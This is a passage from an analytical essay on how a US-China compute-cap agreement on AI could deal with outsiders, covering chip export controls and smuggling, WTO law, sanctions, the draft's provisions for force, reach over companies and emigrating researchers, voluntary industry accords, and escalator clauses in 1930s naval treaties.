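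Washington then began to relax its controls on China too. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny export licences for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It began reviewing applications case by case and imposed a 25% charge. Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips, partly to help its own chipmakers. The US reversal suggests that a ban that depends on one government's policy can change a great deal in a year.

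Smugglers have also evaded the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade, but even the lowest figure is 25 times the 400 chips that could reach the cap in a month. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

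An AI agreement might prevent chip smuggling better than current export controls do. Those controls rely heavily on sellers checking their customers, while Scher and colleagues would track every new AI chip from the factory. China would also help enforce the ban instead of being its target. But legal trade can hide smuggling. The Montreal Protocol had a serious smuggling problem within a decade, and smugglers used the legal trade in recycled chemicals as cover. In 1997 the parties agreed to license all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. An AI agreement would need similar licences from the start, because members would still sell each other large numbers of chips for approved uses.

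American controls also differ from a non-party trade measure because they are meant to preserve a lead, and China can't get them lifted by restraining its AI development. A chip ban gives outsiders a reason to accept the cap only if members lift the ban for those that do. The MIRI draft would require substantial changes from both countries, since the United States would normally have to allow chip sales to China, and China would have to stop companies such as Huawei from selling AI chips to outsiders.

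#### Would denial help an outsider build its own industry?

A state that can't buy chips has more reason to make them. After the 2022 controls, China put more money into its chip industry, including a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Huawei now sells AI chips made in China without EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. But China had been aiming for self-sufficiency since at least 2015, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort.

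Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it has some force for chips. It is much weaker for chipmaking machines, because selling those directly helps the buyer become independent. Members could therefore reasonably sell chips to outsiders that accept monitoring, while refusing to sell them chipmaking machines.

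Smaller outsiders would find it much harder to follow China. If the members included the United States, China and their close allies, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for the first few years of an agreement but less certain over the decades MIRI has in mind. An outsider could also exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP by using a larger number of older chips instead of state-of-the-art ones.

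A shortage of chips might also push an outsider to find more efficient algorithms. MIRI concedes that this could eventually cancel the members' advantage, but expects it to take a state with few chips "many years". The trend that Scher and colleagues cite suggests that overcoming even a hundredfold disadvantage would take about four years.

### Does trade law allow a chip ban?

Most states that could build advanced AI belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members from banning trade with one another or treating one member worse than the rest. A chip ban against a WTO member would therefore need to fall under an exception.

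Article XX of GATT allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. A case about shrimp suggests how this might work. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because the United States was too rigid and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States changed its approach.

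A chip ban would therefore be easier to defend if it depended on an outsider's behavior rather than on whether the outsider had joined. The MIRI draft is weak on this point because it reserves for parties any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and it has no exemption like the Montreal Protocol's for non-parties that comply. It does set only a "presumption" of denial, which leaves some room for exceptions. Adding an exemption would strengthen the legal case and give a reluctant government a way to cooperate without joining.

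Article XXI of the GATT lets a WTO member take action it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. Members could argue that a race to superintelligence is such an emergency. Their argument would be weaker if they had kept up ordinary trade with the outsider in everything else.

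China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO cannot judge questions of national security. The complaint has not led to a ruling. Even if an outsider won such a case, the result might not matter much. The Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. No state has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's bans. Trade law is probably more a reason for drafters to design the ban carefully than to leave it out. A ban on AI services would fall under a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions.

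### Sanctions

If an outsider obtained enough chips anyway, the members could impose broader sanctions. Article XII of the MIRI draft mentions trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps that should normally come before force.

A state may refuse visas, aid or trade to another state unless it has promised otherwise. To seize another government's assets or suspend a treaty with it, a state normally needs a justification, usually that the other state broke international law first. But a non-party that exceeds the cap has not violated the treaty, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Members would therefore have to rely mostly on measures that don't need such a justification.

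The UN Security Council could impose an embargo, or even the cap itself, on states that never joined the agreement, because UN members have to carry out its binding decisions. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The United States and China would need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. The attempt would fail if the outsider were one of those three, and might fail if it were a close ally of one.

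MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world deals with states that seek dangerous technology. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017 despite severe sanctions. Sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but it came more than eight years after the Security Council first imposed them. An outsider could build a large data centre in four months to a year, so sanctions would have a better chance if members agreed on them beforehand and applied them when construction began.

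### When the MIRI draft permits force

Article XII also allows "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may act alone if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. Other parties don't have to join in, and MIRI's *Summary* stresses that they need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against non-parties.

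The draft sets several conditions:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although a party may skip the milder steps in an emergency.
- The party must limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government.
- It must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the targets and sets out when it will stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, or once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware.

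Other parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression or to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

The threshold for action is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Article II of the draft assumes that any AI development exceeding the training limits without permission is aimed at superintelligence. This would include a company in a non-party state that repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1, at about four times the cap. Bombing that company would hardly be proportionate, so much depends on the proportionality condition, and the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it was met.

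#### The self-defence argument

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, and that the danger could grow too large and too fast to stop later. Self-defence may therefore require a state to act before anyone has built superintelligence.

The UN Charter is a serious obstacle to using force against a state that stays out. It bans the use of force between states, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, when there is no other choice and no time to deliberate. But a training run is not an armed attack, and the government that allows it may not mean to harm anyone. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel justified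 the bombing as a way to stop Iraq building nuclear weapons, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

A defender of Article XII could reply that a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe without any government deciding to attack, so there would be no imminent attack to wait for. The traditional test would fit that danger badly. But states would have to accept a new rule, and a rule that let a government bomb another country over what its computers might do would be open to serious abuse.

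The draft agreement cannot by itself give members permission to act against a state outside it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under other treaties. The draft refers to activities "in violation of" its own articles, but a non-party can't violate an agreement that doesn't bind it. The promise not to retaliate also doesn't bind the target or its allies outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's power to authorise force as a precedent, but the council exercises that power collectively, whereas Article XII of the draft would let one government act alone.

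Threats of force could also undermine a state's membership. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if an unlawful threat of force brought it about. A state that joined to avoid air strikes could later claim that it was never bound. Ordinary economic pressure does not clearly void a treaty, which is another reason to rely on chip bans.

#### Force as a pretext

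A government could use the danger of AI as a pretext for attacking another state, or could be mistaken about what that state is doing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, citing stocks of banned weapons that turned out not to exist. Evidence about AI could be harder to judge, because from the outside a data centre that runs existing models can look much like one that trains new ones.

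The public statement and the ban on regime change would help somewhat, since other states could compare what the attacker did with what it promised. The Executive Council's review is weaker, because a finding against an American strike would apparently need America's own vote. The earlier draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* handles this better, because its larger council decides by majority and reports on each action to a conference of all the parties.

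#### A nuclear-armed outsider

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and no state has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since the country tested its first nuclear device.

India and Israel, which both start outside the agreement in Finke's scenario, have nuclear weapons and might well doubt that anyone would risk a nuclear war over a data centre. The threat is believable only if the members think superintelligence would be about as bad as such a war, and the outsider knows they think so. An outsider that builds advanced AI because it thinks the danger is exaggerated may assume the members secretly agree.

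Sabotage would be less likely to start a war than an air strike, but members would first have to find the target. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s or more, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An outsider might train above the cap unnoticed in a data centre between those sizes. Force is therefore mainly a threat to large, visible projects, which are also the projects members could most easily have slowed by refusing to sell chips.

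#### What the draft's authors reply

Scher and colleagues accept that these actions could escalate, but reply that states already use force when they feel threatened enough, regardless of treaties, and that a written rule can at least set limits. They also want to deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence, and think a clear warning does this better than an implied one. MIRI adds that the agreement is meant to avert war by giving states alternatives, including verification and a process for settling disputes.

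The first reply is somewhat persuasive, since Israel and the United States struck Iran without such an article. The alternatives help outsiders much less. Only a party can raise a concern under the dispute process for misuse of Protective Actions, so a non-party accused of building superintelligence has no formal way to show that the accusation is false. The drafters could let it invite inspectors and have members promise not to attack during the inspection.

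The members could also leave out Article XII, and every state would keep whatever right of self-defence it already has. The members would mainly lose their promise not to retaliate against one another. That promise could matter a great deal if the United States struck a data centre in a country friendly to China. But to make it, China would have to decide in advance that it could tolerate such a strike, and it might prefer to leave the question open.

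## How can an agreement reach companies and researchers outside it?

Chip bans, sanctions and threats of force put pressure on governments. But companies train most of the powerful models, and a state has much more legal power over companies than over another state. A developer in a non-member state would need investors, engineers and customers, many of whom are citizens or residents of member states.

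### Legal routes to a private actor

A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but it normally needs the other government's consent to send police or inspectors there. Members of an agreement can therefore be unable to enforce some of the laws they pass about companies and researchers outside it.

A member can regulate everyone in its territory, including a foreign company that rents data centres there. The member can search the building, disconnect the chips and arrest the staff. A developer can escape these powers by moving abroad, unless the member's laws also apply to what it does there.

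States in an agreement can apply its rules to their own nationals who work in countries outside it. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to its nationals wherever they break the convention's rules. The United States used a similar power in October 2022, when it barred its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Some American engineers then left their jobs in China. But people can change their nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

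Companies are harder to regulate abroad, because a company generally has the nationality of the state where it is registered. An American developer's subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi is legally Emirati. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts, and the United States lifted the ban within months. Members of an AI agreement could decide in advance which of them regulates each subsidiary, but a state outside the agreement would have no reason to accept that decision.

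The European Union's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider must usually appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The European Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft.

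The Act regulates sales, though, and exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer can train a model of any size abroad as long as it keeps the model to itself or sells it elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules there. Members of an agreement to cap compute could go further and ban every product of a company that had exceeded the cap anywhere. That would worry most commercial developers but hardly affect a military laboratory with no customers.

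Members can also control know-how. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. It exempts published information and most university research. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule of January 2025 would also have controlled the export of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

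### How port states dealt with lax flags

For a century, shipping companies have been choosing which country regulates their ships. On the high seas, a ship is mainly subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose the flag. American owners began moving ships to Panama in the 1920s, partly to escape stricter rules at home. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, though few of the owners live there.

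In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Partly in response, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in their ports. They detain unsafe ships until the owners repair them, and they publish lists that rank flags by how often their ships are detained. Ships under badly ranked flags face more inspections, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from all the members' ports. Registries that want customers therefore have a reason to improve, and Liberia's flag now has a good record.

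Port states can apply a treaty's rules to visiting ships even if the flag state has not joined the treaty. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, requires its parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than ships from parties. This sets conditions for ships that choose to enter the port but, like a refusal to sell chips, imposes no treaty duty on the outside state.

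An AI agreement could copy this clause. A developer that wanted to sell AI services, rent chips or raise money in a member state would have to show that it had kept to the cap everywhere. Inspectors can board a ship in port, but a model offered over the internet stays in a data centre abroad, so members would need to require training records and site visits as a condition of sale. Tankers carrying Russian oil under obscure or false flags avoid ports that would inspect them closely, and a developer with enough funding from its own government could similarly avoid members' markets.

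### If a laboratory relocates

An American developer might respond to the cap by moving to a state outside the agreement. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research. According to MIRI, section 4 of the article makes it unlawful for parties and "their persons" to fund, host, equip, teach, publish or otherwise help the restricted research, wherever it takes place.

Relocating would therefore not release the founders from the duty, which would still apply to them and to their American investors, suppliers and staff. They would also struggle to take their chips with them, because the draft includes a presumption against sending AI chips to non-parties. The duty covers research as well as large training runs, so it would apply even before the relocated laboratory had enough chips to exceed the cap.

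Article VIII does not apply when nobody involved in a laboratory is a national of a member state. This could happen if the American founders closed their company and an investor in the third state then hired local engineers to rebuild its work from published papers. Members would then have to rely on denying the new company chips and customers.

A member government might also secretly help a laboratory move abroad. MIRI warns that a party could send its research to an unmonitored country, which would damage trust among the members even if the research failed. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors based inside selected organisations. An auditor might notice that a whole team had resigned in the same month, or that a promising project had stopped without explanation. But neither the interviews nor the auditors would help much once the team was working in a state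 that did not admit the auditors.

### If researchers emigrate

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. If this is right, interviewing them is feasible. A hundred interviewers who each saw five people a week could speak to about 25,000 in a year.

The same scarcity makes each departure matter more. MIRI warns that even a few researchers could give an outsider's programme disproportionate capability. A nuclear precedent is A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for uranium centrifuges and went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. The estimate could also become out of date if AI systems took over much of AI research, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, because an outsider would then need fewer experts.

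MIRI wants researchers to know that they could face arrest for crossing the members' red lines, even if they have moved to a non-party state. But extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and a state that hosts the research is unlikely to have banned it. The threat would therefore mainly deter people who wanted to visit or return to a member state.

An agreement's reach also depends on which states are members. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, about 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, but an agreement that included both countries could probably cover most of these people, while one without China would have a large gap. Even if China joined, American nationality law would not cover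 an Indian engineer who left a laboratory in California for one in Bangalore. American trade-secret and export laws could still forbid the engineer to pass on particular secrets, but not to use general skills.

Governments could stop researchers from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's right to leave any country. It allows exceptions for national security, which a government could easily stretch to keep people it merely found valuable.

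Paying people to stay is less intrusive. MIRI proposes funding former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make it more expensive for an outsider to recruit them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the EU, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were significantly less likely to. The survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and most of them were poor at the time. A leading AI researcher today may earn millions, so members would have to pay much more or rely on other motives.

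### If someone outside publishes a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. If a developer in a state outside the agreement trained a model above the cap and published its weights, people in member states could download them within hours.

Article VIII forbids members' own nationals to publish or support restricted research, but it places no duty on a foreign developer that publishes from its own country. Even the ban on members' nationals might be hard to defend in court. In 1979 the US government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

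Members could order websites on their territory to remove the weights, though copies would survive elsewhere. They could also use the draft's chip inspections to keep the model out of large data centres. But the draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips from this monitoring, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek-R1, whose training exceeded the cap, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A small company could therefore run a model of that size on an unmonitored cluster.

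MIRI acknowledges that running AI models would become more dangerous if an outsider developed one more capable than those available in member states. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop training early. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments must also control its use, which takes more invasive measures. One such measure, lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters, would affect many universities and small businesses that had never trained a large model.

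Published weights are therefore the hardest of the three leaks to contain afterwards, so the best defence is to prevent the training run. It would help a great deal if China joined the agreement, because its companies publish many of the strongest downloadable models and would then have to follow the Chinese law implementing the cap.

### What companies have signed themselves

Governments can also ask companies to sign an agreement directly, including companies based in states that have not joined it. Two such texts appeared in autumn 2026.

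Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to do four things:

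- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- assign a committee of independent directors to oversee the results

The companies will also meet to agree on standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. The Accord does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least for now, its own tests.

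France led the second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November. The table lists the signatories of both texts. Its list for the Paris Call comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes the text as still open to new endorsements.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
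|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Other organisations | None | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| Major developers missing | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and all Chinese developers | Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and all Chinese developers |

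Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. The US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Global News also named Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. The confusion may have arisen because Japan attended the meeting.

The Paris Call is broader than the Accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control over an AI system.

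For a company, the most demanding promise may be "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is a real burden where the standards are strict, though the developer's own law probably imposes it already. It requires very little of a developer in a country with no such standards, which is the same problem that lax flags create.

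The Paris declaration on AI safety and security sets no shared limit on risk, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classifies the text as a diplomatic statement.

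These promises could still have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and regulators have used it against companies that broke public promises about privacy. They might also use it against a company that announced outside audits but never had them done. A Chinese developer that signed neither text has made no such promise.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

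A company loses fairly little by accepting controls and audits that its rivals do without, but it could lose its place in the market by pausing development. Two leading developers have made their own commitments conditional on what others do.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

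The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause about safeguards. When OpenAI published the framework, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which the framework presents as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

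There is a good case that both clauses are realistic. If a developer in second place pauses alone, it does not stop the leader, and it may lose the revenue and influence that let it do safety research. If a dangerous model is already freely available, refusing to release a similar one may protect nobody. A company that admits this in advance is arguably more honest than one that makes a promise it would break under pressure.

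But the clauses also let a company escape its commitment. The company itself judges how far ahead it is and how weak its rival's safeguards are, and it earns more if it concludes that its lead is small or that those safeguards are weak. The conditions also work badly if every developer adopts them. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so if each had Anthropic's condition, no more than one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. With OpenAI's condition, each company could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one.

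OpenAI's requirements to announce the change and stay ahead of the rival limit the damage, since outsiders could at least see the change happening. Anthropic's condition concerns a larger step, and it is hard to judge whether a company has a lead because companies do not release all their models. An independent evaluator could make that judgement more credibly than the company.

A partial agreement could remove much of the excuse by binding the main rivals. Some of it might remain, because OpenAI's clause refers to any frontier developer, so one company outside the agreement could be enough to trigger it. National law would have to hold developers in member states to the cap even when their own policies would let them exceed it in response to an outsider.

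### Amodei's proposal to pace development

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to solve this problem: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

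Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right" but made no pledge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

The evaluators would resemble the auditors in Article IX of the MIRI draft. They could help with the second step too, because a company is more likely to slow down if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals have. But neither Altman nor Musk promised a particular pace. *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel* (2026), a French report, describes talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about cooperating on safety. The talks followed a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a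 US-led standards body.

Competition law makes the second step risky without government help. Companies that agree to delay better products may break American antitrust law even if their motive is safety. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives a defence against antitrust claims to companies acting under a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government for national defence. But the government would have to want such an agreement, and the French report notes that both the American and Chinese governments had rejected calls to slow AI development.

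An American pacing agreement would also leave out Chinese developers unless they joined separately. The participants would probably want permission to speed up if those developers came close to catching up, which would reintroduce the condition in Anthropic's policy. A cap agreed by the American and Chinese governments would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit is not colluding with its rivals. It would also apply to companies such as Meta whether or not their leaders thought it necessary.

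## What may members do when an outsider catches up?

Like companies that agree to slow down, governments that agree on a cap will probably want permission to speed up if an outsider comes close. A safeguarding clause lets them do so while the agreement continues, and a withdrawal clause lets them leave. The most detailed safeguarding clauses come from the naval treaties of the 1930s, whose negotiators had particular outsiders in mind.

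### The 1930 naval treaty and its two holdouts

In the Washington Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. The ratio for the three largest navies, the American, British and Japanese, was 5-5-3. In London in 1930, the five tried to limit smaller warships too, but Italy demanded equality with France, and France refused.

The other three went ahead without them. Part III of the new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, caps the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan only. France signed the treaty but never ratified it, according to Hansard (1935), the record of British parliamentary debates.

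Article 21 was an early escalator clause. A member could increase its tonnage if it judged that new construction by a state outside Part III materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other two members how much it would add and why, but it did not need their agreement. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. For example, Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, and Japan 105,500. If Britain added 15,000 tons (10%) because of French building, the United States could also add 15,000 and Japan 10,550.

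The clause protected each member against outsiders while keeping the three navies in proportion. It was unclear enough that American officials disagreed about whether they could build heavy cruisers in response to another member's extra light ones. Part III set no limits for France and Italy, so a member could invoke the clause without showing that either had done anything unusual.

The members seem to have used this freedom modestly. In 1936, the treaty's last year, all three relied on Article 21 and a rule on transfers between categories to keep tonnage over their limits, according to *Retention of naval tonnage*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Otherwise they would have had to dispose of it by the end of December.

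### A treaty without Japan

The Washington Treaty ran until 31 December 1936, and a party that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. One party's notice would end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. (The treaty lasted less than fifteen years, though Finke puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period.) In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system.

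The two years gave the others time to negotiate a replacement. Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936. Italy, then under sanctions for invading Ethiopia, also refused to sign. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that would run until the end of 1942. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, the American negotiator (Davis, 1936) regretted that Japan and Italy were absent and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. Without Japan, the others would not limit how many ships they built, so they limited only the size of each ship and its guns.

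NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* also required members to send one another details of each new warship at least four months before they started building it. Members could not build oversized ships for outsiders either. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, so a member that felt threatened had to rely on other provisions. The table lists the main ones.

| Provision | What triggers it | What members may do | Delay |
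|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | A Washington Treaty power fails to accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Fit battleships with 16-inch guns | None; the limit rises automatically |
| Article 24 | A member goes to war and considers its naval defence materially affected | Suspend any or all obligations | Prompt notice; the others consult before suspending theirs |
| Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or acquires a battleship, aircraft carrier or submarine over the limits | Exceed the limits as far as each considers necessary for its security | Three months from the first notice, for consultation |
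| Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects a member's security | Change the year's building programme, within the limits on size | Three months, for consultation |

Under a useful exception in Article 26, a member could not treat another member's lawful shipbuilding as a change of circumstances, so Britain could not cite American ships that complied with the treaty as a reason to change its own plans.

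### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

The 14-inch limit on guns depended on Japan agreeing to it by a deadline. In early 1937 Britain prepared an appeal to Tokyo, which the Office of the Historian has published. Britain planned to ask whether Japan wanted to be the only government opposing 14-inch guns, and to warn that invoking the escalator clause could bring down the whole treaty system. Japan did not accept the limit, and that was enough to raise it to 16 inches. The members did not have to prove that Japan was building anything.

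The US government asked again in June. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, Hull (1937) explained that President Roosevelt would soon have to choose the guns for battleships already under construction.

The members used their new freedom differently. The United States had designed two new battleships to take either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and it fitted the larger ones, although the ships' armour could not withstand 16-inch shells. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new ships because redesigning them would have delayed them by eighteen months. Not every member therefore moved up to the higher limit, and the change helped most where a member had prepared in advance. Members of an AI agreement would also want to prepare, by gathering chips and data for a larger training run, but their partners might mistake this for preparation to cheat.

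### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

By early 1938 there were many reports that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit. On 5 February the three members asked Japan about its plans and warned that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports as authentic (quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, an online library). A week later Japan refused to give any assurances, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

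The Japanese ambassador in London privately asked what assurances would be enough. The American diplomat Johnson reported the Foreign Office's answer in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would have to state that it had no ships outside the limits, finished or under construction, and did not intend to build any. It would also have to give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes and warn the members of any change. Britain was willing to give Japan similar information in return and to keep the figures secret. This did not work, and British officials had not expected it to.

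The members still lacked proof. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, US Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limits, and France had not been able to confirm one. Later in March, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull still thought Article 26 would be legally safer, although its wording did not let anyone build a bigger ship. He agreed to use Article 25, proposed citing Japan's silence as the reason, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks took too long.

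The United States and Britain gave notice on 31 March, which started the three months of consultation. They disagreed about what should replace the old limit. The American ambassador, Kennedy, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that Britain thought even a high limit better than none, and that France feared a building race among its neighbours. The United States had wanted no limit, but on 3 May it offered 45,000 tons as the lowest it would accept. Hull then told the British to accept that or recognise that each country was free to build what it liked.

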